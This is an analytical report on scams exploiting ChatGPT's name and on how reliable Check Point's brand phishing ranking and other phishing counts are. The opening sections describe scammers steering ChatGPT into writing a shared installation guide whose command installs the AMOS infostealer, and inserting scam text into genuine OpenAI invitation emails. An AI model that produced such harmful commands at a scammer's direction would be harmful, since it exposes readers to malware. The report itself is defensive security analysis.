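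Apple's built-in check on downloaded apps did not warn the owner, because it doesn't inspect commands typed into Terminal. Huntress got similar results from several other searches about freeing up space on a Mac. The company blames manipulated search rankings, but also says the links appeared above the ordinary results, where Google usually shows advertisements.

Kaspersky (2025) announced on 15 December that scammers were paying for Google ads on searches such as "chatgpt atlas", the name of OpenAI's web browser. According to Kaspersky's *Infostealer has entered the chat* (2025), the ad was titled "ChatGPT™ Atlas for macOS – Download ChatGPT Atlas for Mac" and opened a shared conversation that looked like an installation guide. The scammers had prompted ChatGPT to write the guide, then removed the earlier messages. The guide's single command fetched a script from atlas-extension[.]com. The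 script kept asking for the Mac's password until the user typed the right one, then installed AMOS and a backdoor, a program that lets the scammers control the computer remotely.

A line above the chat described the page as a copy of a conversation between ChatGPT and an anonymous user. Someone who had never seen a shared chat might not realize that this meant a stranger had published the instructions.

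Kaspersky calls the Atlas guide a variation of ClickFix, while Huntress says its own case was not ClickFix because it had no fake human-verification test. They disagree only about the name, since victims in both cases pasted a command that installed the same infostealer. Kroll's *New AMOS infection vector highlights risks around AI adoption* describes another case, in which ChatGPT instructions presented the command as a fix for a common technical problem.

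It is unclear how many people followed such instructions. KELA counted fewer than 1,000 infostealer infections on Macs in 2024 and over 70,000 in 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Track 2.9 Billion Compromised Credentials* (2026). Those totals include infections from every source, and the shared chats became known only in December 2025.

### Scam text in genuine OpenAI emails

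A month later, Kaspersky (2026) reported that scammers were using OpenAI's platform to send their emails. Anyone who registers an organization on the platform can invite colleagues by email and give the organization a name containing any characters. The scammers typed their whole message into the name field, including a link or phone number, and entered their targets' addresses as the colleagues to invite. OpenAI's system then sent each target an invitation with the scam text in place of the organization's name.

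Some of the messages advertised adult services. Others said that a subscription had renewed for a large sum and gave a number to call to cancel it. Victims who called reached a scammer. The text was out of place in an email about joining a project, but the scammers counted on people reading only the alarming part.

The fake bill of October 2024 passed the standard email checks only for an unrelated shipping domain. These invitations came from OpenAI's address, so checking the sender would reveal nothing wrong.

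PayPal had the same problem in December 2025. ThaiCERT's *Scammers Exploit PayPal “Subscriptions” Feature to Send Phishing Emails from Legitimate Domains* (2025) describes scammers who opened merchant accounts and paused a subscription, which made PayPal notify the victim. They had filled a field meant for a customer service address with a message saying that the victim had bought something for more than $1,300 and should call a number to dispute it. Any service that lets strangers put free text into its official emails has this weakness.

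IT-Branschen reports that in a later campaign, employees of the security company Push Security received genuine invitations to an OpenAI organization called "Push Security Inc.", which their employer had not created. Anyone who joined would have been working in a ChatGPT workspace belonging to the attackers.

### Whether a scam at a real address is impersonation

A scammer can pose as a company on the company's own website. The Atlas guide, for example, was a page on OpenAI's real site whose title offered OpenAI's browser for download. The scammer wanted visitors to think that OpenAI had written the instructions, and the page's location made this more believable.

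The disk-space conversation abused readers' trust in ChatGPT, but it was impersonation only in a loose sense. Its author didn't claim to be OpenAI, and ChatGPT may well have produced the words. Still, readers thought they were getting the chatbot's ordinary advice, when a stranger had steered it to produce a harmful command.

Among the invitation emails, a false renewal notice imitates OpenAI if the reader thinks the bill is for ChatGPT. An advertisement for adult services is sent through OpenAI but imitates nobody. The fake workspace impersonates the victim's employer and relies only secondarily on OpenAI's real name.

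Rankings may include only some of these scams, depending on what they count. Check Point defines brand phishing as impersonation by email, a fake website or both. A false renewal notice fits that definition, but the Atlas guide doesn't, because a search advertisement led its victims to a real website. A count based on lookalike domains would miss both scams, so ChatGPT's share in it would leave out some scams that depend heavily on its name.

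### What a thief gains from a paid AI account

Card data is the most direct gain, and there is good evidence that scammers collect it. They get it from the fake billing page, not from inside an account. Neither Microsoft nor MailGuard traced what happened to the cards afterward. eSentire's *Hackers are celebrating holidays big this year*, a security company's survey of criminal markets in late 2025, puts the price of a stolen card at $5 to $20. A thief who has taken over an account may not need the card number, since the service charges the owner for whatever the thief uses.

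That paid usage is also well documented. eSentire found sellers offering these deals on ChatGPT subscriptions:

| Offer | Seller's price | OpenAI's price |
|---|---|---|
| Shared Plus account, one month | $6.99 | $20 |
| Shared Plus account, one year | $34.99 | $240 at the monthly rate |
| Shared Pro account, one month | $24.99 | $200 |
| Pro on an account set up by the seller, one month | $80 | $200 |
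| Upgrade of the buyer's own account to Pro, one month | $120 | $200 |

The seller of the shared accounts said buyers would use them alongside the original owner. The seller also claimed 168 sales of Plus, which would have brought in between $1,200 and $5,900 at the advertised prices. eSentire thinks such sellers probably pay for subscriptions with stolen cards or take logins from infostealer logs, but it did not trace any particular account.

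Kirk (2026) of Okta, a company that manages logins for other businesses, describes far larger losses in *Inside the underground market for AI access*. One software architect received a $25,000 bill in April for usage he had not authorized, and another organization's bill reached nearly $1 million before anyone stopped the fraud. Kirk doesn't name the AI providers. A Plus subscription has a fixed price, so bills this large presumably came from accounts that are charged by usage. Software developers connect to such accounts with an API key, a code that lets a program use the service at the owner's expense. Infostealers take API keys as well as session tokens.

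Kirk's team examined infostealer data from 5,871 computers that was released in August 2026. It contained thousands of working session tokens for large technology and AI companies, and dozens of working API keys. Resellers can offer access to AI models for 70% to 90% less than the official price. Theft explains only part of the discount. For example, a reseller called Poison Claude, with nearly 900 active users, relied on free $100 credits that Amazon gives to new cloud customers. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese grey market sells Claude API access at 90% off* reports that resellers in China combine stolen credentials with other savings, such as secretly substituting a different model for the one the customer paid for.

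Stolen ChatGPT logins are plentiful and cheap. IBM (2026) reported that infostealers exposed more than 300,000 in 2025, and says its researchers found them listed for sale. eSentire saw infostealer logs containing an OpenAI login priced at $10 each, and a list of 25 logins that someone was giving away. In *Infostealers nab 300,000 ChatGPT credentials* (Hurley, 2026), Ryan Anschutz of IBM said the volume was in line with the year before and reported no sign that infostealers were singling out AI applications. Infostealers probably took most of these logins along with everything else on the computer, as they had in 2023.

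Much less is known about what thieves do with private conversations. Anyone who logs in to an account can read the history saved there. Security companies mostly describe harm that could happen. IBM warns that thieves could steal sensitive data or tamper with a chatbot's answers, and Anschutz imagines an intruder quietly watching what a company is developing, but neither cites a case. James Shank of the security company Expel told Hurley that the world had not yet seen all the ways attackers would abuse these logins. The nearest thing to a documented trade in conversations comes from the Chinese resellers, who collect their customers' prompts and the answers to sell as training data for AI.

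It is also mostly an assumption that a stolen AI account can let a thief into an employer's systems. This becomes more plausible as companies connect chatbots to their files and email, and eSentire argues that a single account could one day give a thief control over many connected services. For now, it describes access to chat logs and "a few connectors". Kaspersky's Vladimir Gursky warned, in comments published by IT Voice, that fake versions of programming tools such as Claude Code could expose companies' source code and confidential data. That danger comes from malware on a developer's computer and does not depend on access to an AI account.

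In documented cases, attackers still get into companies through ordinary work logins, as they did in the intrusions Microsoft described in September 2026. The scammers behind the Claude appeal probably wanted the same kind of access, which didn't require the victim's Claude account.

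## The July 2026 report that put ChatGPT in tenth place

Check Point published its ranking for April to June 2026 on 23 July, according to Infosecurity Magazine. A day later Davison (2026), in *Microsoft still top phished brand, but ChatGPT now on the radar*, gave the ten shares to one decimal place:

| Place | Brand | Share of brand phishing attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Microsoft | 22.6% |
| 2 | LinkedIn | 11.6% |
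| 3 | Google | 6.7% |
| 4 | Apple | 5.8% |
| 5 | Amazon | 5.2% |
| 6 | Adobe | 3.8% |
| 7 | Facebook | 1.9% |
| 8 | WhatsApp | 1.4% |
| 9 | PayPal | 1.3% |
| 10 | ChatGPT | 1.1% |

ChatGPT accounted for 1.1% of brand phishing attempts. Scammers posed as Microsoft about twenty times as often and as LinkedIn about ten times as often. There is a clear gap between Adobe in sixth place and Facebook in seventh, and the last four brands are within 0.8 percentage points of one another.

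### What the headlines made of it

In its headline, TechRadar's *Be careful where you click* said that ChatGPT "joins Microsoft, Google in most-impersonated brands online". All three are on the list, but the headline suggests that scammers impersonate them on a similar scale. The article itself gave ChatGPT's share as 1.1% and said that it was far behind Microsoft. Abdullahi (2026), in *ChatGPT Enters Top 10 Phishing Brand Ranking*, also called the share small and put ChatGPT in the same tier as PayPal, WhatsApp and Facebook, which is a fairer comparison. Mitchell (2026), in *Microsoft tops brand phishing list in Q2 2026 report*, did not mention ChatGPT in the headline.

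The articles mostly got the scale of the impersonation right but were less careful about whether it was growing. TechRadar wrote of "continued growth", and Check Point Research's weekly bulletin, *27th July* (2026), said that attackers "increasingly targeted" users of well-known AI platforms. There is no earlier figure to show growth, because Check Point's lists stop at tenth place and ChatGPT had never been on one. Abdullahi took the ranking as proof that criminals had decided ChatGPT was worth faking, but they had decided that by December 2022, when the first fake app reached Apple's store.

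Some accounts also changed what the percentages measured. Check Point gave Microsoft's 23% as a share of brand phishing attempts, but Infosecurity Magazine and Check Point's own bulletin left out the word "brand". About a third of the phishing emails that Park and colleagues studied didn't pose as a company. If the same is true of phishing in general, ChatGPT's 1.1% of brand phishing would be about 0.7% of all phishing.

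### The brands below tenth place

The ten shares add up to 61.4%. The other 38.6% of attempts impersonated brands that Check Point didn't name. None can have had a larger share than ChatGPT, so there must be at least 34 of them, even allowing for rounding. Together they attracted more attempts than Microsoft and LinkedIn combined. With so many brands, some may well be just behind ChatGPT, and a slightly different count could have put one of them in tenth place.

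Many of the unnamed brands are probably banks. Check Point says banking was the third most imitated sector, after technology and social networks, yet no bank is in the top ten. Scammers can pose as any of hundreds of banks, and customers of one bank have little reason to open a message from another, so banking can attract a lot of phishing without any single bank ranking highly.

The list also ranks products separately from their owners. Microsoft owns LinkedIn, and TechRadar added the two together to get 34.2%, which is 31 times ChatGPT's share. Meta owns Facebook and WhatsApp, which total 3.3%. In a ranking by owner, OpenAI would still have 1.1% and would move up from tenth place to eighth at best. It could rank lower if a company with several brands that the list doesn't name overtook it.

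Both ways of counting are reasonable. A fake LinkedIn message and a fake Microsoft login page are different scams aimed at different accounts, so there is good reason to count them separately. But the choice affects the rankings, so ChatGPT's tenth place is less exact than it sounds.

### The three earlier quarters

Check Point has published a list like this every quarter for years. The next table compares the July ranking with the previous three, which come from the company's *Microsoft Dominates Phishing Impersonations in Q3 2025*, *Microsoft Remains the Most Imitated Brand in Phishing Attacks in Q4 2025* and survey for early 2026. Check Point rounded the earlier shares to whole percentages. A dash means the brand was outside the top ten.

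| Brand | Jul–Sep 2025 | Oct–Dec 2025 | Jan–Mar 2026 | Apr–Jun 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 40% | 22% | 22% | 22.6% |
| LinkedIn | 2% | 1% | 6% | 11.6% |
| Google | 9% | 13% | 9% | 6.7% |
| Apple | 6% | 8% | 11% | 5.8% |
| Amazon | 3% | 9% | 7% | 5.2% |
| Adobe | 3% | 2% | – | 3.8% |
| Facebook | – | 3% | 2% | 1.9% |
| WhatsApp | – | – | 1% | 1.4% |
| PayPal | 3% | 2% | – | 1.3% |
| ChatGPT | – | – | – | 1.1% |
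| Spotify | 4% | – | – | – |
| Booking | 2% | 2% | – | – |
| DHL | 2% | 1% | – | – |
| Dropbox | – | – | 2% | – |
| Tesla | – | – | 1% | – |
| YouTube | – | – | 1% | – |
| All ten together | 74% | 63% | 62% | 61.4% |

Microsoft's share fell from 40% to 22% in a single quarter, then hardly moved for the next two. Check Point did not explain the fall, and presented Microsoft's first place that quarter as the continuation of a trend. The share had swung widely before. Check Point put it at 57% in the second quarter of 2024. It was 32% at the end of that year, according to ITEdgeNews' *Check Point Unveils Q4 2024 Brand Phishing Trends*, and 36% in early 2025, according to BusinessGhana's *Check Point Research Unveils Q1 2025 Brand Phishing Trends*. It then fell to 25%. Swings of more than ten points in a quarter are common for Microsoft, and each is several times ChatGPT's whole share.

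LinkedIn's share changed the most in the July report, rising from 1% to 6% to 11.6% over two quarters. The second increase, 5.6 percentage points, was five times ChatGPT's share. The combined share of LinkedIn and its owner, Microsoft, rose from 23% to 28% to 34.2%, while Microsoft's own share stayed level. None of the headlines mentioned LinkedIn. The rise may have been a return to normal, since LinkedIn had ranked third with 7% in the second quarter of 2024.

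The lower half of the list changes often. Five brands (Microsoft, LinkedIn, Google, Apple and Amazon) were in all four rankings, while eleven others appeared in the remaining five places. Tesla came ninth in early 2026 with 1%, almost the same share as ChatGPT, and Check Point listed it without comment. It was off the list again the next quarter.

The share a brand needs to make the list also varies. In the second quarter of 2024, Instagram came tenth with 0.7%, and ChatGPT's 1.1% would have put it seventh, ahead of DHL, Adidas, WhatsApp and Instagram. In the third quarter of 2025, DHL came tenth with about 2%, so a brand with 1.1% would have missed the list.

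ChatGPT may have entered the top ten without its share rising. YouTube was tenth in early 2026 with a share that Check Point rounded to 1%, so its actual share could have been anywhere from 0.5% to just under 1.5%. If YouTube had 1.3%, ChatGPT could have been just outside the list with 1.2%, then entered it three months later with a slightly smaller share. That may be unlikely, but it fits everything Check Point has published.

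### How a share can rise without any new attacks

ChatGPT's share could have risen between the third quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026 without scammers sending more fake ChatGPT messages, because the share also depends on how many attempts impersonate other brands. Microsoft impersonations are by far the largest part of the total.

Take an observer who records 10,000 attempts in the first period. Of these, 4,000 imitate Microsoft, which gives it the 40% that it had in the third quarter of 2025. A small brand accounts for 85, or 0.85%. Then the scammers who pose as Microsoft become less active and everybody else carries on exactly as before:

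| | First period | Second period |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that imitate Microsoft | 4,000 | 1,752 |
| Attempts that imitate the small brand | 85 | 85 |
| Attempts that imitate all other brands | 5,915 | 5,915 |
| Total | 10,000 | 7,752 |
| Microsoft's share | 40% | 22.6% |
| The small brand's share | 0.85% | 1.1% |

The small brand's share has risen by 29%, to the figure that Check Point gave for ChatGPT, without a single additional message. The same result comes from a general formula, which holds whenever only Microsoft's attempts change:

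new share = old share × (100 − Microsoft's new share) ÷ (100 − Microsoft's old share)

Here that is 0.85 × 77.4 ÷ 60, or about 1.1.

This example illustrates what the published shares can't rule out, not what happened, and for some brands it is clearly wrong. If only Microsoft's attempts had changed, LinkedIn's share would have risen from 2% to about 2.6%, but it reached 11.6%. Google's would have risen from 9% to 11.6%, but it fell to 6.7%. Scammers clearly changed their habits in other ways over those nine months.

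Nearly all of the fall in Microsoft's share came before the end of 2025, so it can't account for a rise in ChatGPT's share between the first and second quarters of 2026. On the assumptions in the table, the small brand would already have had 1.1% in the last quarter of 2025. It would have stayed off the list for two quarters only because the brands in tenth place had slightly more, and would have joined when enough higher-ranked brands fell below it.

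Conversely, a rise in Microsoft's share can lower another brand's share. *Microsoft still tops brand phishing rankings* (Gibson, 2026) reports that Microsoft's share went back up to 33% in the third quarter of 2026. If only the number of phishing attempts impersonating Microsoft had changed, a brand with a 1.1% share would have slipped to 0.95%, even though scammers were using its name as often as before.

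The number of attempts behind each share would show whether fake ChatGPT messages had doubled, stayed level or fallen. Check Point must have those numbers, since it needed them to calculate the shares.

### What Check Point discloses about its data

Check Point defines brand phishing and names the quarter, the ten brands and the three most imitated sectors. In the press release *Microsoft Accounts for 40% of All Phishing Attacks in Q3 2025*, Dembinsky (2025), the company's data research manager, writes that its researchers analyse worldwide attack data stored in a system called ThreatCloud, and that the company protects over 100,000 organisations.

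That is a large base, but an unusual one for measuring phishing in general. Check Point's customers are organisations, so its products probably detect more of the phishing that reaches people at work than at home. This would favour Microsoft, whose logins are valuable mostly because they give access to workplace systems. It could also understate the use of ChatGPT's name, since somebody who pays for ChatGPT Plus themselves may get the fake bill in a private mailbox. Check Point doesn't say how large either effect is.

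Check Point's report on the second quarter leaves out the total number of attempts, so nobody else can tell whether ChatGPT's 1.1% came from many scammers or a few. Microsoft saw one batch of 4,500 fake ChatGPT bills on 5 May. If Check Point had recorded about 410,000 attempts over the quarter, a batch of that size would account for ChatGPT's entire share. If it had recorded ten million, the same batch would make up less than 0.05% of all attempts.

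The report doesn't define an attempt either. In 2024 Check Point ranked brands by their appearance in "brand phishing events", and more recently it has used "attempts". Its examples from late 2025 include a fake Roblox game found through users' browsing and a fake Facebook login page that arrived by email. The ranking may therefore combine emails with visits to web pages, but Check Point doesn't explain how it weighs them. The choice of unit can move a brand from last place to first, as in the invented example of the mail service, the bank and the chatbot.

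The report also doesn't break the shares down by country. Its cases are international, including an Apple login page in Russian and a fake Uniqlo online shop for a country where the clothing company doesn't operate. But scammers often concentrate on a few countries at a time, as those behind the fake bill did with Switzerland, Austria and South Africa. An observer with many customers in those three countries would record a higher share for ChatGPT than one whose customers are mostly in Japan.

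Check Point's English post names the tenth brand as ChatGPT, but the German announcement, which appears in Mittelstand Cafe's *Check Point Software* (2026), lists the same nine brands in the same order and then "OpenAI". Check Point most likely has a single entry for both names, because its English post illustrates ChatGPT's place with an email that imitated an OpenAI payment notice. If so, the 1.1% covers scams that use either name. If ChatGPT has its own entry, the figure leaves out scams that mention only OpenAI.

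The ranking still has some value despite these gaps. Check Point presumably counts the same thing for every brand in a given quarter, and Microsoft's lead is too large for any plausible change of method to remove. But a different method might change which brand places tenth and which eleventh.

### What Check Point sells

Check Point has a commercial interest in how people read its ranking, because it sells protection both to impersonated brands and to companies whose employees receive the false messages. Its survey for early 2026 describes the two products. The first searches the internet for pages that misuse a customer's brand and gets them removed, and the second includes email filtering. The July report ends by recommending both.

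There is no sign that this affected the figures. A vendor inventing numbers to frighten its customers would probably have chosen a figure higher than 1.1%, and the company gains nothing from ChatGPT being tenth rather than Tesla or DHL. The company's interest is more likely to affect what it emphasizes. Microsoft comes first every time, so a newcomer or a returning brand gives the company something new to announce in each report.

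Brands also entered or re-entered the list in earlier reports. LinkedIn returned at the end of 2024, and Mastercard entered in early 2025. Spotify ranked fourth with 6% in the second quarter of 2025, its first appearance since 2019, according to BusinessGhana's *Check Point releases Q2 2025 Phishing Trends*. PayPal and DHL entered in the third quarter, and Facebook in the fourth.

### Whether ChatGPT's place is a "strong signal"

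Check Point calls ChatGPT's arrival in the top ten "a strong signal of where attacker attention is heading next". It says that as people come to depend on AI tools for paid subscriptions and daily work, those tools become as attractive to criminals as "any bank or tech giant".

Much of the best evidence that scammers had become more interested in AI services comes from outside the ranking. Within a few weeks that spring, scammers sent out fake ChatGPT bills in bulk and put the names of Claude and DeepSeek on false appeals and installers. It would be reasonable to draw that conclusion from these scams alone.

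The ranking partly supports the comparison with banks and technology giants. ChatGPT ranked above any individual bank and came within 0.2 percentage points of PayPal, whose accounts hold money. But Microsoft's share was twenty times ChatGPT's, so the comparison with technology giants doesn't hold up. Scammers may also use ChatGPT's name more than the 1.1% figure suggests, since the ranking probably leaves out scams on ChatGPT's real site.

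Another point in the company's favour is that Microsoft and LinkedIn together accounted for 34.2% of attempts in the second quarter, up from 28% in the first. That left a smaller share for all other brands, so one that kept the same share gained relative to the rest.

But the ranking has only one quarter's figure for ChatGPT, which is almost no evidence of where attention is heading. Check Point has read similar entries as signs of a shift before, with mixed results. When PayPal and DHL returned to the list in the third quarter of 2025, Check Point said this reflected a renewed focus on financial platforms and shipping services. Both had left again by early 2026. PayPal came back in the spring with 1.3%, down from 3%, but DHL didn't. Facebook's return at the end of 2025 lasted longer, though its share fell from 3% to 1.9%.

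Of the precedents, Spotify gives the most reason to doubt that ChatGPT will stay on the list. It entered in fourth place, with more than five times ChatGPT's share, but was off the list two quarters later. Like ChatGPT, it has a huge number of subscribers who pay every month and would be annoyed to lose the service, so a large base of paying customers evidently doesn't guarantee a lasting place.

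The ranking is therefore decent rather than strong evidence that scammers used ChatGPT's name regularly in the spring of 2026, about as often as PayPal's among the attempts one company recorded. The case that their interest was growing depends on the campaigns themselves.

### The forecast that AI platforms will keep climbing

Check Point predicted that AI platforms would "keep climbing this list in future quarters." Davison quotes Dembinsky as saying that attackers are "moving quickly toward the AI platforms". He added that brand phishing was "entering a new phase". Gibson reports that Dembinsky's colleague Ian van Rensburg used the same phrase about the next quarter's results.

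The prediction is hard to test. "Keep climbing" assumes a climb that had barely begun, since the list included only one AI product, in last place. The company doesn't say whether it means rank or share, whether it means ChatGPT or AI products generally, or how many quarters the climb should take. ChatGPT could reach ninth place by gaining a little over 0.2 percentage points, or because scammers impersonated PayPal less over the summer. To reach the top five with the other shares unchanged, ChatGPT would need almost five times its share.

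LinkedIn is the best argument that such a rise is possible. It was tenth at the end of 2025, with 1%, and second six months later. Check Point expects AI services to follow because people increasingly use them for payments and work, and that reasoning is sensible. A stolen AI login could also become more useful as companies connect chatbots to their files and email. If it gave scammers as much access as a Microsoft login does, they would have the same motive to steal it. That hasn't happened yet in the documented cases, so scammers have less reason to imitate an AI company's login page than Microsoft's.

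Tenth place has been a poor guide to what comes next for other brands, though three cases are too few to give odds. LinkedIn rose sharply. DHL was tenth in the third quarter of 2025, rose one place with a smaller share, and then disappeared from the list. YouTube was tenth in early 2026 and immediately dropped out, although Pogorelec (2026), in *Cybercriminals favor Microsoft over Apple and Google in brand phishing attacks*, notes that it was among the biggest climbers in the third quarter.

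The forecast could also be right about AI but wrong about the list. The makers of the fake DeepSeek installers distributed the same malware under half a dozen names, depending on which product was in the news. If scammers divided their efforts evenly among ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek, each might account for 1% of attempts. Together they would account for 5%, nearly as much as Amazon, but possibly none of them would make the top ten. Similarly, banking is the third most imitated sector, but no bank is on the list. Check Point doesn't publish a share for AI services as a group.

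## What other counts of phishing show

No other published count confirms ChatGPT's tenth place. Guardio's top ten for the same three months includes no AI service. APWG and the Cybercrime Information Center publish the total numbers of phishing sites and imitated brands but don't name the brands. Kaspersky ranks ChatGPT first, but its ranking covers only fake AI programs.

### Guardio's top ten for the same quarter

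Guardio, which analysed the fake ChatGPT extensions of 2023, sells a browser extension and a phone app to private users and ranks brands by the phishing it detects among those users. The first two columns of the table come from the lists Guardio published in the first half of 2025. The next two come from its *Microsoft Overtakes Facebook as Most Imitated Brand in Q4 2025 Phishing Attacks* and *The Brands Scammers Impersonated Most in Q1 2026*, and the last comes from its *Microsoft tops most imitated brands list third time in a row*.

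| Place | Jan–Mar 2025 | Apr–Jun 2025 | Oct–Dec 2025 | Jan–Mar 2026 | Apr–Jun 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Steam | E-ZPass | Microsoft | Microsoft | Microsoft |
| 2 | Microsoft | Microsoft | Facebook | AT&T | Steam |
| 3 | Facebook | Steam | Roblox | Steam | Netflix |
| 4 | Roblox | Facebook | McAfee | Facebook | WhatsApp |
| 5 | SunPass | Roblox | Steam | McAfee | Xfinity |
| 6 | E-ZPass | Coinbase | AT&T | Telekom | Yahoo |
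| 7 | USPS | Netflix | Amazon | Google | Facebook |
| 8 | EZDrive Massachusetts | American Express | Google | Coinbase | Ledger |
| 9 | Netflix | Telegram | Yahoo | Yahoo | Coinbase |
| 10 | WeTransfer | Australian Government | Coinbase | USPS | Amazon |

No AI service appears in these fifty places. For the quarter missing from the table, July to September 2025, Guardio named Facebook, Microsoft and Roblox as the most impersonated brands. Tom's Guide's *Check your inbox* (2026) presented the October to December list as the ranking for all of 2025. Roblox, McAfee and Steam were third, fourth and fifth on that list.

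In the spring of 2026, Guardio and Check Point ranked the same brand first, but only Microsoft, WhatsApp, Facebook and Amazon appeared on both lists. LinkedIn was second on Check Point's list, with 11.6%, but wasn't on Guardio's. Since a list can omit a brand with a share that large, the absence of a brand with 1.1% is weak evidence that scammers weren't using its name.

Guardio's list is weak evidence against the idea that Check Point understates ChatGPT impersonation because fake ChatGPT Plus bills go to private mailboxes. If that effect were large, ChatGPT should rank higher among Guardio's private users, but it is outside the top ten. Guardio publishes ranks but not shares, so ChatGPT could be eleventh or fiftieth. The same kind of scam is common among these users under Netflix's name. Netflix ranks third partly because of emails claiming that a payment has failed and the account will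 close within 24 hours.

### What APWG counts

APWG's main figure is the number of phishing sites, which it also calls attacks. Its members and the public forward suspicious emails to it, and members also submit web addresses. In the second quarter of 2026, APWG recorded 1,069,681 attacks, 10.1% more than in the first. It recorded 425,808 of them in June, the most in any month since April 2023.

APWG also counts email campaigns by subject line, and that count rose 136% over the same two quarters, from 35,583 to 83,951. Some of the increase may reflect better reporting, because mail systems sometimes stop people from forwarding phishing emails to APWG. Phishing grew by a tenth or more than doubled, depending on which APWG figure one uses.

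The reports for the quarter covered 941 brands, half of which were attacked five times or fewer. The Cybercrime Information Center, which the consultancy Interisle runs, counted 1,598 brands between May and July. Over the year to April 2026, it counted 3,375 brands and 4.25 million attacks, more than twice as many as the year before.

These numbers are mostly consistent with Check Point's statement that scammers "aren't spreading their efforts across thousands of brands". Half of APWG's 941 brands, at five attacks each, would account for fewer than 2,400 attacks, or about 0.2% of the total. Scammers imitate thousands of companies in a year, but they imitate most of those companies very rarely. *Registration, Detection, and Deregistration* (2025), a study of phishing domains, found that the 200 most targeted brands accounted for 90% of the domains in its data.

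If ChatGPT's 1.1% share also held for the attacks APWG counted, scammers would have built nearly 12,000 fake ChatGPT sites in three months, compared with about five for a typical brand.

### How one quarter can reorder a list

APWG doesn't rank brands, but one of its members, Crane Authentication, ranks industries. In the second quarter of 2026, Crane put "SaaS / Webmail" first, with 29.1% of attacks. SaaS, or software as a service, means programs people use over the internet. ChatGPT would fit in that category, but so would Microsoft's office software, so we can't tell from the figure how many of the attacks involved AI services.

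The order was quite different three months earlier, when telecoms companies came first with 33% and software and webmail had 20%, according to APWG's *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 1st Quarter 2026* (2026). Telecoms then fell to 4.2%. Crane's Matthew Harris thinks the scammers moved on to other companies that offer webmail.

The shares could have changed like this without scammers switching targets. The third column below shows what the shares would have been if attacks on telecoms companies had dropped and all other attacks had stayed the same. It uses the formula that gave the small brand its 1.1% when Microsoft's share fell.

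| Industry | First quarter | Second quarter if only telecoms attacks had changed | Second quarter, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telecoms | 33% | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Software and webmail | 20% | 28.6% | 29.1% |
| Financial institutions | 8% | 11.4% | 11.4% |
| Payment services | 8% | 11.4% | 13.2% |
| Social media | 8% | 11.4% | 8.5% |
| Online shops and retail | 8% | 11.4% | 5.2% |
| Cryptocurrency | 5% | 7.1% | 7.2% |
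| Deliveries | 3% | 4.3% | 9.6% |

The shares of attacks aimed at software and webmail, financial institutions and cryptocurrency all ended up almost exactly where the fall in telecoms' share alone would have put them. The share aimed at delivery companies rose much further, so scammers probably turned to those companies. Whether the number of webmail attacks rose depends on Crane's total for the quarter, which APWG's report doesn't include. Webmail attacks rose by about 45% if that total stayed level, but barely changed if it fell by 30%.

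The top-ranked sector had changed before. Financial institutions led narrowly with 18.3% in APWG's *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 2nd Quarter 2025*, while social media and webmail tied for first at 20.3% each in its *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 4th Quarter 2025*.

Individual brands can jump even further. Check Point's *Walmart Jumps to Top Spot as the Most Impersonated Brand* (2023) reports that the American supermarket chain rose from sixth place to first in one quarter, with 39% of attempts. By 2026 it was not in the top ten. E-ZPass, a toll service for drivers in parts of the United States, ranked first on Guardio's list in the spring of 2025, ahead of Microsoft. Guardio had found three toll services in the top ten the previous winter. AT&T, an American phone company, rose from sixth to second in early 2026 because of two waves of text messages. One said that customers' reward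 points were about to expire, and the other warned of service disruptions in places with real outages.

### Kaspersky's count of fake AI programs

Only Kaspersky, among these observers, publishes figures for several AI services side by side. From January to early May 2026, Kaspersky (2026) detected more than 92,000 attacks by malware or unwanted programs disguised as AI services. ChatGPT was the disguise in 49% of them (about 45,000), and Claude and Gemini in 18% each (about 16,500 apiece).

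This is good evidence that scammers used ChatGPT's name more than any other AI service's, at least for fake programs. It also covers a kind of scam that Check Point's ranking may partly miss. But ChatGPT's 49% is a share of AI-themed attacks only, so it can't be compared with the 1.1%.

IT-Online reports that between January and April, Kaspersky blocked almost 415,000 attacks that posed as the messaging and meeting apps Telegram, WhatsApp, Zoom or Microsoft Teams. That is about nine times the number for ChatGPT, even though it covers only small and medium-sized businesses and the AI count covers all of Kaspersky's customers.

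Kaspersky's figures for ordinary phishing are absolute numbers, so they help check Check Point's percentages. Kaspersky's *Spam and phishing in 2025* reports 554 million blocked attempts to follow phishing links. Tech Edition (2025) reported in late November that 576,873 phishing attempts that year had involved Spotify, or about 0.1% of Kaspersky's annual total. Check Point put Spotify's share of brand phishing at 6% in one quarter of 2025 and 4% in the next. Kaspersky's total includes phishing that imitates no brand, and its Spotify figure leaves out the last weeks of the year. But even if only a tenth of the 554 million attempts involved a brand, Spotify's share of brand phishing would be about 1%.

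### How much email 1.1% might be

Microsoft detected about 7.6 billion phishing emails in the second quarter of 2026, or 84 million a day. It sorts them by technique and purpose, so the total doesn't show what share impersonated ChatGPT. Microsoft saw up to 100,000 fake ChatGPT bills on the campaign's busiest day, which would have made up roughly one in 800 of an average day's phishing emails.

Converting Check Point's 1.1% into a number of emails requires knowing what share of phishing imitates a brand, and estimates vary widely. Park and colleagues put it at 63.5% of emails, while Guardio cites the security company Abnormal AI's figure of 12% of phishing attacks. Applied to Microsoft's total, the higher figure would mean 53 million fake ChatGPT emails in the quarter and the lower one 10 million. Neither is a real estimate, because Check Point's customers don't receive the same mix of mail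 as Microsoft's, but a 1.1% share could easily amount to millions of emails.

### Why the lists disagree

Much of the difference between Check Point's and Guardio's lists probably comes from whom the companies protect. Check Point's customers are organisations, and its list includes LinkedIn and Adobe, which many people use at work. Guardio's list includes a games shop (Steam), a film service (Netflix) and an American home internet provider (Xfinity).

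The presence of Xfinity, AT&T and toll services on Guardio's list also suggests that many of its users are in the United States. A list from another country could look very different. In South Korea, the security company AhnLab found that 53.6% of phishing texts in early 2026 impersonated financial institutions, according to Digital Today's *AhnLab releases Q1 2026 phishing text message trends report*. Email filters don't scan text messages, so they would miss the phishing that AhnLab counted.

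Even APWG's report contains two conflicting rankings of industries. Crane, an APWG member, found that 11.4% of attacks targeted financial institutions. ZeroFox, another member, mainly reports on social media, where finance ranks first with 27.1% of cases and technology has 5.9%. Its cases include fake profiles and unauthorised logo use as well as phishing.

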